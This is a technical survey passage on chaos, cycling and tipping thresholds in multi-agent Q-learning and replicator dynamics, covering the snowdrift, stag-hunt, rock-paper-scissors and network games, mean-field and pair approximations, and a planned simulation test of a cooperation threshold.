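The games exposed to cycling and chaos are those in which cooperation becomes less attractive as more agents cooperate. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth 4 to each driver and costs 2 in total, which they split if both shovel. A driver therefore gets 3 if both shovel (CC), 2 if only that driver shovels (CD), 4 if only the other does (DC) and 0 if neither does (DD). In a large population with random partners, cooperating earns 2 − 3x more than defecting when a share x cooperates,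 so the equilibrium is x = 2/3.

This is the two-route map again, with a = 3α and b = 2/3. The equilibrium is stable when α < 3. At α = 4, cooperation alternates between 38 and 95 per cent. Average cooperation is still 67 per cent, but the average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.43. A learning rate of 3 is very high for payoffs of this size, because a payoff difference of 1 would change the odds twentyfold in one round. But if all payoffs were 100 times larger, the threshold would be 0.03.

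For large-batch Q-learners in the same game, exploration pulls the policy back toward an even split and changes the condition to

α [1 + 3x(1 − x)/T] < 2

where x is the rate of cooperation at the rest point. At T = 1 this holds for every learning rate up to 1. At T = 0.1 it fails above α ≈ 0.25, which is well within the ordinary range for Q-learning. At α = 0.3, the population alternates between 36 and 91 per cent cooperation.

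## Chaos in complicated games and the limits of prediction

Some games produce chaos even when the learning steps are vanishingly small, because the continuous learning equation is itself chaotic. This kind of chaos is impossible in a single-state game between two agents with two actions each. Their joint policy moves in a plane, where the equation's paths cannot cross, so it must settle or approach a loop. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos in such games, but for learners that update in discrete steps. With a third action or a second state, the continuous equation has enough dimensions that it can be chaotic.

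### Rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models two players learning rock-paper-scissors with the replicator equation. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. On a tie, the first player gains a small amount ε and the second loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

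In this game, players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it, because learning keeps the product of the six action probabilities constant and that product is largest at the equilibrium. The constant product also prevents any probability from falling to zero, and the policies keep moving forever.

Every path that Sato and colleagues computed with ε = 0 was regular. With ε = 0.25, whether the motion was regular or chaotic depended on the starting point. They started both players at 50 per cent rock and varied how often the first player initially chose paper. The motion was chaotic when that player started at 1, 2 or 3 per cent paper and regular at 4 or 5 per cent. The 4 per cent start also became chaotic when ε was 0.5. Systems of this kind typically have a regular path arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so a forecaster may be unable to predict which type of motion will occur.

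The largest Lyapunov exponent at ε = 0.25 was 0.049 per unit of time. At that rate, an error of one in a million in the starting probabilities grows to 0.1 after about 235 units of time. Measuring those probabilities ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 47 units. Forecasts for real learners fail sooner, because sampling noise adds new errors at every update.

### Random games with many actions

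*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examines how common chaos is in randomly generated two-player games. Each player had 50 actions, so the two policies together had 98 free probabilities. The payoffs came from a normal distribution and stayed fixed while the players learned.

At each update, a player calculates each action's expected payoff against the other player's current policy. The action's new score is (1 − α) times its old score, plus this payoff, and the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β · score). The parameter α is the rate of memory loss, and β is the sensitivity to scores. When updates are small, only the ratio α/β matters, and it corresponds to the temperature T in Q-learning. The other important parameter is the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs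 are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The table combines Galla and Farmer's results with those from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018), which extends the model to more players and to positive correlations.

| Payoff correlation Γ | High α/β (short memory) | Low α/β (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | One rest point | Several rest points |
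| Near zero | One rest point | Cycles and chaos |
| Negative | One rest point | Chaos, with the most dimensions near Γ = −0.6 |
| −1, two players | One rest point | One rest point unless α = 0 |

The boundaries between regions are blurred because two games drawn with the same settings can behave differently. Small changes can also matter within a region. In one example from Sanders and colleagues, with three players and 20 actions each, learning followed a cycle at α = 0.038 and was chaotic at α = 0.037.

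In the most chaotic of Galla and Farmer's examples, an action's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² before players used the action again. An ordinary Q-learner would never play such an action again, so it could not learn that the action had become profitable. The map therefore describes players who know what their unplayed actions would have earned.

Galla and Farmer's map may not predict how agents learn in a game with a clear structure, because such a game can be very untypical of the random games they drew. They argue that the map makes prediction possible for any given complicated two-player game, since that game could have been one of their draws. Suppose that two agents each choose how many units to give the other, from 0 to 49, and that each unit lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. The correlation between their payoffs is −0.6, the value at which the random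 games were most chaotic. But giving one unit less always raises an agent's own payoff by exactly 1, whatever the partner does, so the partner's policy has no effect on which actions the agent comes to prefer. Both agents therefore settle at every temperature.

### More players

Sanders and colleagues derived the boundary of the stable region for games with very many actions. With p players and unrelated payoffs, the rest point loses stability when α/β falls below

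√(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718. This threshold rises with the number of players, and for negative Γ the unstable region grows without limit. In zero-sum games, chaos with two players requires perfect memory, but with three or more it occurs over a range of α/β. Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players.

That conclusion assumes that β increases in proportion to N^((p−1)/2), where N is the number of actions per player. Without this scaling, players in a large game would choose almost at random, because each action's expected payoff averages over so many combinations of the other players' actions that the actions differ little in expected payoff. Learners with a fixed temperature don't adjust β this way. The last column converts the threshold into an ordinary temperature, for payoffs with a standard deviation of 1.

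| Players | Threshold in rescaled units | Threshold temperature with 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.00016 |

If the payoffs and the temperature stay the same, adding players to a random game therefore makes this rest point more stable.

The simulations used two players with 50 actions each, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4. These were roughly the largest games that the computers could handle, since the number of payoffs grows quickly with the number of players. A game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs. For each setting, Sanders and colleagues ran the learning rule from 500 random starting points. The predicted boundary was quite accurate for two players. With five players, learning settled in part of the region where the theory predicts instability, probably because the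 theory assumes far more than four actions per player.

A run counted as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 updates. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so this count may include a few that would have settled later.

### Matching pennies with two states

Adding a second state can make even a two-action game chaotic. In the version of matching pennies studied by Geng and colleagues, the first agent earns 1 in one state if the two agents' choices match, and in the other state if they differ. The second agent earns 1 whenever the first does not. The game changes state each time the first agent plays its first action.

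The two agents each have one free probability in each of the two states, which makes four in total, as many as in rock-paper-scissors. At γ = 0 neither agent takes the next state into account, so learning in each state is a separate two-dimensional problem and the policies trace closed loops. At γ = 0.5 learning in each state affects learning in the other, and the motion becomes quasi-periodic, meaning it combines several rhythms and never exactly repeats. At γ = 0.95 the motion is chaotic.

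Geng and colleagues tested for chaos by shifting the starting policies by 0.001. The shifted and original paths were indistinguishable at discount factors (γ) of 0 and 0.5 but moved apart at 0.95. The largest Lyapunov exponent was zero up to a critical discount factor between 0.5 and 0.95, and positive above it. A high discount factor therefore makes learning unpredictable in this game, though it can make cooperation stable in the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma.

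An entropy bonus counteracts the chaos. Geng and colleagues prove that the bonus, measured in the logarithms of the action probabilities, contributes a rate of volume change of

−N K (M − 1) α η / T

for N agents, K states and M actions per agent. For this game the rate is −4αη/T, so doubling η doubles the contraction. Because the reward part of the equation can expand volume, the total shrinks for certain only if the bonus outweighs it.

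Even then learning may not settle, as in Sato and Crutchfield's chaotic rock-paper-scissors, because a chaotic path can end up on a set with zero volume. The evidence that a bonus ends the chaos in two-state matching pennies comes from simulations in which all ten random starting points led to policies that play each action half the time. Any positive bonus makes learning converge if it starts near that outcome, but it is not known how large the bonus η must be to guarantee convergence from every start.

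### Volume as a test for chaos

Cheung and Piliouras applied the same idea in reverse, using growing volume as a sign of chaos. If a small region of starting points in d dimensions grows in volume by a factor V, it must stretch by a factor of about V^(1/d) in at least one direction, which moves some of its points apart. Exponential growth in volume therefore implies exponential growth in errors.

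For two actions the calculation is short. Let D₁ be the sum CC − CD − DC + DD for the first agent's payoffs, with its own action first, and D₂ the same sum for the second. One step of multiplicative weights, with learning rate α, multiplies a small area in the plane of the two log-odds by

1 − α² x(1 − x) y(1 − y) D₁D₂

The area grows if D₁ and D₂ have opposite signs. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, D₁ is 4 and D₂ is −4. Near the equilibrium, the area doubles about every 6,900 updates at α = 0.01 and every 690,000 at α = 0.001. In a symmetric game, D₁ and D₂ are equal, so the area never grows. This test therefore finds no chaos in the one-state Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt or the snowdrift game.

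The volume grows because the learning steps are finite. In zero-sum games, the continuous replicator equation preserves volume. Smaller steps slow the growth, even relative to the speed of learning. Growing volume is also weaker evidence than the word "chaos" implies. The guarantee of growth holds only while every action probability stays above some minimum, and two players who spiral outward in matching pennies meet this definition of chaos.

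*Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) extends the test to other two-player games. It splits each game into a zero-sum part, which expands volume, and a part in which both players receive the same payoff, which contracts it. The net change in volume is the sum of the two effects. In one of the paper's three-action examples, the relevant shared payoffs are a quarter as large as the zero-sum ones and cancel only a sixteenth of the expansion.

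Cheung and Tao also found the exact condition for volume never to shrink anywhere. The sums D₁ and D₂ must not have the same sign in any block formed by two actions of each player. Small changes to the payoffs usually don't break this condition, so a randomly drawn game has a positive probability of meeting it. They take this as evidence that chaos is a substantial problem for learning in games.

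However, that probability can be tiny. With independent payoffs, it is one half when each player has two actions but below 10⁻¹⁸⁸ when each has 50. The larger game contains 625 blocks that share no payoffs, and all of them must meet the condition, which each has an even chance of doing. Cheung and Tao's second criterion doesn't help much, since with 50 actions it requires the shared part to be less than a fiftieth the size of the zero-sum part. A game that fails both criteria may still be unpredictable, because volume may grow in some regions. For large random games, Galla and Farmer's simulations are the better guide.

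The effect also depends on the algorithm. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which extrapolates from the last two payoffs, shrinks volume in zero-sum games but expands it in games with shared payoffs. A designer who uses it to stabilise competition could therefore make learning less predictable among agents with shared interests.

### What can still be predicted

Chaos limits forecasts of the path the agents' policies will take, but not forecasts of the parameter values at which chaos begins. Sanders and colleagues give a formula for this threshold in random games, and Geng and colleagues found theirs by computing the Lyapunov exponent at many values of γ. Neither method requires an accurate forecast of the policies at a given time.

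The overall pattern of motion can be predictable too. In *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), a model of the chaotic rock-paper-scissors game at ε = 0.25, learned from data, produced paths that looked almost identical to the true ones when viewed in slices.

If chaotic motion has only a few dimensions, an observer can also make short-term forecasts by finding similar moments in the past. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at about five dimensions, beyond which the method needs an enormous amount of data. The chaotic motion that Galla and Farmer describe often has far more dimensions than that.

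In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, average payoffs equal those of the Nash equilibrium, even on chaotic paths. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this case with chaos caused by large steps, which also lowers average performance, as in the congestion games.

Regret also stays bounded in every game, as it does under the Q-learning equation. For the replicator equation the bound is easy to derive. The logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the agent's average payoff. Adding up these differences over time gives the agent's total regret for not having always played action a:

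ln p(a) at the end − ln p(a) at the start

Since p(a) cannot exceed 1, the total regret never exceeds the initial value of −ln p(a). For a player who starts with all three actions equally likely, that limit is ln 3, or about 1.1. After 1,000 units of time, the player's average regret is therefore at most 0.0011 per unit.

### Games that can imitate any system

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that learners following the replicator equation in a suitable two-player game can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. As an example, they built a game whose learners follow the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model and textbook example of chaos.

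The construction starts with a system of polynomial equations, or approximates the original system with one. Each product of variables, such as x²y, becomes a new variable with its own equation. The growth rate of every new variable is then a weighted sum of the others, as in models of competing species. Rescaling the variables to add up to 1 turns them into action probabilities, and the weights become the payoffs.

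*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) uses this construction to convert a known polynomial system, which can carry out any computation, into a game where learning can do the same. The starting policy encodes the program and its input, and the policy enters a particular region if and only if the program eventually stops.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. So no algorithm can decide, for every game and starting policy, whether learning will ever reach a given region or whether it will converge to an equilibrium. This limit is stronger than the one chaos imposes, because it remains even if the forecaster knows the payoffs and the starting policy exactly.

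The result applies to a very artificial pair of learners, which must start with identical policies and follow the noise-free equation. Andrade and colleagues show that the game needs at most about 10¹⁷ actions, and they expect that far fewer would be enough. For multiplicative weights, which takes discrete steps, they proved only that the algorithm can reproduce a computation of limited length if its step size is small enough. Running such a computation always settles whether it stops within that limit. They leave open whether the algorithm can simulate every computer.

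### Why small, structured games are different

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every game, but we can still prove results about a particular game. Andrade and colleagues note that undecidability may not apply to specific games. In potential games, such as the giving game, the Q-learning equation cannot cycle or become chaotic, however many actions the agents have.

It is less clear whether learning in the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma can be chaotic. The game has four free probabilities, as many as the chaotic version of matching pennies, so it has enough dimensions for chaos. If the agents are identical and start with the same probabilities, only two remain, the rates of cooperation in the good and the bad state, which is too few for the continuous equation to be chaotic. For agents that differ, Geng and colleagues' stability conditions guarantee only that learning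 without an entropy bonus returns to a stable convention if it starts close enough. Forecasts for pairs that start far from any convention rely on simulated paths.

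## Populations and networks of learners

To forecast how two learners will behave, researchers can track each learner's estimates. Doing this for a thousand learners is impractical, so they instead track a distribution, which gives the share of the population that holds each possible set of estimates.

The average policy alone is not enough to predict where a population will end up. Suppose a large population plays the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 at T = 0.1. The hunters meet random partners and update their estimates for both actions at every step. If every hunter cooperates 70 per cent of the time, the population is just above the boundary at 0.69 and moves to full cooperation. Now suppose instead that two groups have merged, so that 70 per cent of the hunters have settled on the stag and 30 per cent on the hare. This population has the same average but ends in defection. The stag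 hunters' estimate for cooperating is 1 higher than their estimate for defecting, while the hare hunters' estimate for defecting is 2 higher than theirs for cooperating. As all of them adapt to the same mix of partners, the stag hunters begin to defect some of the time before many hare hunters have switched to cooperating.

### Mean field

The usual simplification comes from physics. In a mean-field model, each agent responds to the population's average policy instead of to particular partners. Hu, Leung and Leung (2019), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, derived such a model for softmax Q-learners that update only the action they have just played. At each step an agent plays against m randomly chosen opponents and receives the average payoff. Its estimate for action a drifts at the rate

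dQ(a)/dt = α p(a) [ r(a, x̄) − Q(a) ]

where p(a) is its probability of playing a, and r(a, x̄) is the expected reward of a against the average policy x̄.

Now picture each agent as a point whose coordinates are its estimates. The drift moves the points around. No agent appears or disappears, so the density ρ of points in any small region changes only as agents flow in and out:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇ · (ρv)

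This is a continuity equation, where v is the velocity given by the drift equation. A third equation gives x̄ as the average of the agents' softmax policies over ρ. Together, the three equations describe the whole population, however large it is.

Hu and colleagues compared the model with simulations of 1,000 agents in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The average estimates in the simulations nearly matched the model's, and pairing each agent with 50 opponents per step gave much the same result as pairing it with all 999 others. They also started a stag hunt from three different distributions, and the model's predictions tracked the simulations each time.

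This is good evidence for the learning paths, but it doesn't test a tipping point. The stag hunt has payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 1, and the exploration setting corresponds to T = 0.5. At that temperature the model has only one rest point, where the agents hunt the stag about 98 per cent of the time.

At a rest point of a mean-field model, all agents face the same average partner and so hold the same estimates. The critical temperature for the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 is therefore 0.321, the same as for two identical hunters. The distribution of estimates does change which starting points lead to which convention. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) uses one variable for both a single learner's policy and the state of the population, which is safe only if the learners start alike. In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (2022), Hu, Leung and colleagues concluded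 that the replicator model of Q-learning is inappropriate for populations and replaced it with a continuity equation that also covers other exploration rules.

Exploration also sustains some cooperation in populations. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) studies Q-learners in a public goods game, where each agent can contribute to a shared pot. The learners settled at about 70 per cent defection, although the game's only Nash equilibrium is full defection.

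### Why size makes a transition sharper

At T = 0.3, cooperating stag hunters hunt the stag 94 per cent of the time, and the boundary of their basin of attraction is at 81 per cent. The share that hunts the stag in a given round typically varies by 7.5 percentage points among ten independent hunters, but by only 0.75 points among 1,000. As the population grows, a chance collapse below the critical temperature therefore becomes much rarer, and the switch at the critical temperature more closely resembles a phase transition in physics.

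This argument fails if the agents' choices are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents, the share of 1,000 hunters who cooperate varies about as much as it would among ten independent hunters. Agents that share a neural network, like those of Yamaguchi or of Weng and Lee, may be much more strongly correlated, so the number of agents overstates the effective size of the population.

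Mean-field theory can also be wrong about very small populations. In the snowdrift game described earlier, it predicts that each driver shovels about two-thirds of the time when exploration is low. But when the same two drivers keep meeting, one ends up shovelling while the other waits, just as two players in the congestion game settle on different routes.

Limited contact can change the outcome even when there are many agents. Leung, Hu and Leung (2022), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, added random fluctuations to the equations to represent local interaction and incomplete information. In their model, a population with few interactions and little information can reach a qualitatively different outcome from one in which everyone interacts with everyone.

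### Tracking linked pairs

On a network, an agent keeps meeting the same neighbours and adapts to them, so a cooperator's neighbours may cooperate more often than the average agent. Pair approximation accounts for this by tracking the distribution of linked pairs instead of single agents.

An agent's neighbours are hard to model because their behaviour depends on their own neighbours, and so on across the network. Pair approximation tracks only the dependence between direct neighbours. It assumes that once an agent's estimates are known, learning about one of its neighbours gives no further information about the others. This assumption works best when an agent's neighbours have little contact with one another, and is poor in a tightly knit group, where they are also each other's neighbours.

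Chu and co-authors applied the method to games with changing states in 2023, for learners that ignore both the state and the future. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, extended it to full Q-learning. Every link in their network has its own game, which can be in a good or a bad state. Their equation for pairs has three parts:

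- The states of the links change at a rate that does not depend on the learning rate α.
- The estimates drift at a rate proportional to α.
- Random fluctuations spread the estimates out at a rate proportional to α².

If α is small, the states reach their long-run frequencies before the estimates have changed much. Those frequencies can then replace the changing states in the model, which removes the fluctuations. In simulations with 100 agents, this simplified model matched the learning paths when α was below about 0.001. It also worked on random networks with different numbers of neighbours. Agents with more neighbours learned faster, because having k neighbours is like learning from a batch of k games.

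The game was an easy test of the time scales, though. Its next state depends only on the agents' actions and not on the current state, so it is unsurprising that the states reached their predicted frequencies within a single step. A fishery that takes years to recover would need a much smaller α.

The main example is a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.8 and T = 1. A cooperator gives up 0.5, and its partner gains 5 in the good state or 1.2 in the bad one. The next state is good with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation and 0.3 after any defection. In both the simulations and the equations, cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent in each state. When the benefit was 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge.

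Geng, Barfuss and Chen describe the first result as convergence to full cooperation, but it is probably a long metastable phase. If everyone always cooperates, the good state is worth 3.8 more than the bad one, and cooperating raises the chance of reaching it by 0.5. Cooperating therefore gains

0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 − 0.5 = 1.02

At T = 1, a softmax agent whose estimates favour cooperation by 1.02 cooperates only 73 per cent of the time. That lowers the gain for its neighbours, and the only rest point at which all agents behave alike has them cooperating about 45 per cent of the time. These agents update only the estimates for actions they play, as did the pair of Q-learners that Goll and colleagues found cooperating for two million steps at the same temperature and discount factor. The pair equations include these uneven updates, so they also reproduce the cooperative phase. Their agreement with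 the simulations therefore doesn't show that the phase lasts.

### An abrupt switch on a grid

The clearest recent example of an abrupt collapse in a large population is in *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study places 10,000 ε-greedy Q-learners on a square grid, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. The payoffs are 1, −b, 1 + b and 0, so defecting always earns b more than cooperating. Each agent observes how many agents among itself and its four neighbours cooperated in the last round.

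Each agent also has a reputation between 0 and 1, which rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. Reputation changes what the agents learn from. If R is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, its reward is

(1 − R) × its own payoff + R × its neighbours' average payoff

Among reputable neighbours, an agent thus learns to care about their payoffs, so these are not ordinary selfish learners.

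The population reached full cooperation for b up to 0.42. At higher values it switched abruptly to full defection. Near b = 0.47, runs that differed only in their random starts ended either at about 80 per cent cooperation or at none. Zhao and colleagues describe this as hysteresis-like. The simulations show two stable outcomes at the same b, but they don't show cooperation failing to recover after b rises and falls again.

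Simulation found this threshold, and the theory came afterwards. Zhao and colleagues built a pair approximation that puts the collapse at b ≈ 0.45 and produces a full hysteresis loop. It starts from the observation that a cooperator gives up b but raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. Cooperating therefore brings the higher reward when

R > 4b/(1 + 5b)

At b = 0.45, the neighbours' average reputation has to exceed 0.55.

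The match with the simulations is less impressive than it looks, because the predicted 0.45 depends on a parameter that Zhao and colleagues chose. The theory replaces ε-greedy choice with a softmax, and they set its sensitivity to 25. In the theory, cooperators end up with a reputation of 1 and defectors with 0, so R is the fraction of neighbours who cooperate. With four neighbours, R can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the agents always took the action with the higher reward, apart from random exploration, the predicted behaviour could change only where one of these values crosses the threshold. For b between 0 and 1, that happens at b = 1/11 and b = 1/3, not at 0.45.

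The theory also leaves out the learning rate α and the discount factor γ, although cooperation survived in the simulations only when α was small and γ was large. Ding and colleagues found much the same for pairs. Zhao and colleagues assume that the estimates adjust quickly to the current pattern on the grid, on the grounds that a small α makes the estimates change slowly. Geng, Barfuss and Chen assume the opposite, that the estimates adjust slowly, and a small α supports their assumption instead.

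The theory also leaves out clusters, because a model of pairs cannot represent their size. Near the threshold, defectors spread first, and cooperation recovers only if some clusters of cooperators survive and grow large enough to expand. This recovery can be extremely slow. In one example at b = 0.47, cooperation took on the order of 100 million steps to spread across the grid.

Mean-field approximations can also miss other spatial patterns. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a public goods game in which cooperation jumps twice as the return on contributions rises, first to a moderate level and then to a high one. A chessboard-like pattern of cooperators and defectors helps the first jump and hinders the second. On a perfect chessboard, half the agents cooperate, but each agent's neighbours all do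 the opposite of what it does. A mean-field approximation would wrongly assume that half of each agent's neighbours cooperate.

### Neighbours matter more than numbers

Sanders and colleagues' work on random games suggested that learning becomes less stable as players are added. In their games every player affects every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied networks where agents play a separate two-player game with each neighbour and add up the payoffs. They proved that the Q-learning equation converges to a single equilibrium from every start if each agent's temperature satisfies

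T > ½ δ × (largest number of neighbours)

Each link has a matrix whose entries are the sums of the two agents' payoffs for each joint action. δ is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector. In zero-sum games δ is 0, so any positive temperature is enough.

The total number of agents does not appear in the bound. Suppose 15 agents play the Shapley game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors with δ = 2. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so a temperature above 2 guarantees convergence, and adding another thousand agents would not change that threshold. If every agent is linked to every other, the guarantee requires a temperature above 14.

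Hussain and colleagues also looked for the lowest temperature at which simulated learning settled. As agents were added, this temperature did not change in the ring and rose in proportion to their number in the fully connected network. In a star, where one hub is linked to every other agent, it rose more slowly than the bound. They guessed that a different measure of the network would give a tighter result. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) proved this for networks with the same game on every link, in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*.

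| 15 agents playing the Shapley game | Most neighbours | Guaranteed above (2023) | Guaranteed above (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 14 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The simulated agents updated every action with its exact expected reward, so these experiments leave out the noise and uneven updates of ordinary Q-learning.

*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to random networks, where learning converged with 200 agents when links were sparse. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) estimates where learning typically becomes unstable in random competitive games. That boundary again depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the total number of agents. The formula is exact only for games with very many actions.

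These bounds are safe but can be far too high. For two stag hunters with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, δ is 9.6, so the 2023 bound guarantees a single equilibrium above T = 4.8, but the true threshold is 0.321. Subtracting 3.25 from an agent's payoffs when its partner cooperates, and 1.25 when its partner defects, does not affect learning, because the difference in payoff between the agent's own actions stays the same. It lowers δ to 3 and the bound to 1.5, which is still almost five times the true threshold.

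Convergence is also not the same as cooperation, since the single equilibrium above this threshold is the defecting one.

The number of neighbours matters here because agents add up their payoffs. Stag hunters with k neighbours face incentives k times as large as those with one, so cooperation survives up to T = 0.321k, or 0.64 in a ring, where k = 2. If agents averaged their payoffs instead, as in Hu and colleagues' mean-field model, the threshold would be 0.321 for any number of neighbours.

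### A threshold carried from one algorithm to another

In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, Lovett and Fu (2026) derived a threshold for one learning rule and then tested it on another. In their game, N players each choose a position on a line along which a resource is spread. At every point, the players divide the resource in proportion to their influence there. A player's influence falls off with distance as a bell curve of width σ, called the player's reach.

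When reach is wide, all players gather at the average position of the resource. When it is narrow, they do better by spreading out. For players who follow the gradient of their payoff, the pull toward the shared position is proportional to 1/σ². The incentive to separate is proportional to σ_B²/σ⁴, where σ_B is the standard deviation of the resource, times a factor (N − 2)/(N − 1) for the number of players. The two balance at

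σ = σ_B √((N − 2)/(N − 1))

The group splits below this threshold. The threshold is zero for two players, so they never split, and it approaches σ_B as the number of players grows.

Lovett and Fu then ran independent Q-learners on the same game. These agents observe only their own position and rewards, choose from a grid of positions, and explore with a mixture of softmax and random choice.

| Players | Threshold from the formula | Gradient ascent | Independent Q-learning |
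|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.188 | about 0.169 |
| 6 | 0.239 | 0.238 | about 0.226 |

The bifurcation reappears under Q-learning, but at a reach 11 per cent below the formula's prediction with three players and 5 per cent below it with six. Exploration also blurs the bifurcation by scattering the players' final positions. With three players at σ = 0.15, part of the scatter comes from a cycle in which the players chase one another along the line. Gradient ascent produces the same cycle.

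Lovett and Fu suggest that the grid causes the shift, because it limits how precisely an agent can detect a small advantage in moving off-centre. Exploration could also cause it, because the advantage is tiny just below the threshold and a softmax chooser would barely respond to it. Runs with finer grids and lower temperatures could separate the two explanations. The players compete for a fixed total, so this game has no cooperation that could break down. A similar shift in a cooperation game could be larger or go the other way.

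## Testing a predicted threshold by simulation

The threshold of T ≈ 0.321 for the stag hunt comes from the rest points of an equation, and Leonardos and Piliouras's simulations of the game also used that equation. Testing the threshold requires running the learning algorithm itself and comparing the results with a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong.

### Writing down the forecast first

The learners have to match the equation. Two hunters with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 keep their policies fixed for a batch of K rounds, then move both value estimates toward the batch averages at learning rate α. Setting γ to 0 removes the future term, along with any doubt about whether T applies to total or average rewards. The equation then makes these predictions:

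- Pairs that start out cooperating keep cooperating up to T = 0.321. They cooperate about 88 per cent of the time just below that temperature and less than 1 per cent just above it.
- Pairs that start out defecting never cooperate more than half the time, at any temperature.
- Changing α or K moves the collapse only through noise, so the shift shrinks as α falls or K grows.
- If a stag is worth 4.5 instead of 4, cooperation collapses at T ≈ 0.577.

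Ordinary Q-learners are worth running as well. Goll and colleagues' map implies that they tip at about 0.217 when γ = 0.8, so the same experiment can show which model fits which learner.

### Running the sweep

The experimenter discards an initial stretch of updates, called the burn-in, and measures the share of cooperative choices after it. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) applies this method to deep Q-learners and warns that the results can depend on the length of the burn-in. For the stag hunt, the equation gives a minimum length. With α = 0.01, a pair at T = 0.322 takes about 7,500 updates to drift past where the cooperative rest point used to be. A burn-in of 20,000 updates is therefore reasonable, and it would need to be ten times as long with α = 0.001.

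The upward sweep starts with cooperating hunters at T = 0.25, holds each temperature until the burn-in and measurement are over, and carries the estimates over to the next temperature. The downward sweep starts with defecting hunters at T = 1. Only the upward sweep should jump in this game, although many systems with hysteresis jump in both directions.

Raising T continuously would make the measured threshold too high. *The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable* (2025) explains that when a parameter drifts through a saddle-node bifurcation, a noise-free system jumps only after the parameter has passed the bifurcation point, by an amount that grows as the drift rate to the power 2/3. If T rose by 0.01 every 1,000 updates at α = 0.01, cooperation would seem to last until T reached about 0.34.

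Each setting needs many random seeds. If half of 50 runs collapse, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is 37 to 63 per cent. With eight runs, the number Rudd-Jones and colleagues used, it is 22 to 78 per cent. Batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, each with α at 0.1 and 0.01, would cover a wide range of noise levels. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021) made a smaller comparison of this kind, for a single agent with batches of 128 and 1,024. The equation described learning from large batches well and took roughly a hundredth of the computing time.

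### Critical slowing down

Suppose a small disturbance lowers both hunters' estimates of the advantage of cooperating by e. They cooperate a little less, which lowers the true advantage by a·x(1 − x)·e, where a = 3/T and x is the rate of cooperation. The estimates therefore recover only in proportion to the difference, e[1 − a·x(1 − x)]. The return time, in which a disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size, is

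1 / (α[1 − a·x(1 − x)])

The table gives return times for α = 0.01. The last column shows how strongly a pair's estimates correlate with their values 100 updates earlier.

| T | Rate of cooperation | Return time in updates | Correlation over 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 110 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 240 | 0.66 |
| 0.31 | 0.92 | 330 | 0.74 |
| 0.32 | 0.89 | 950 | 0.90 |

At the critical temperature, a·x(1 − x) equals 1 and the return time is infinite, an effect called critical slowing down. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues list three symptoms that can serve as warnings: slower recovery, higher autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own past) and larger variance.

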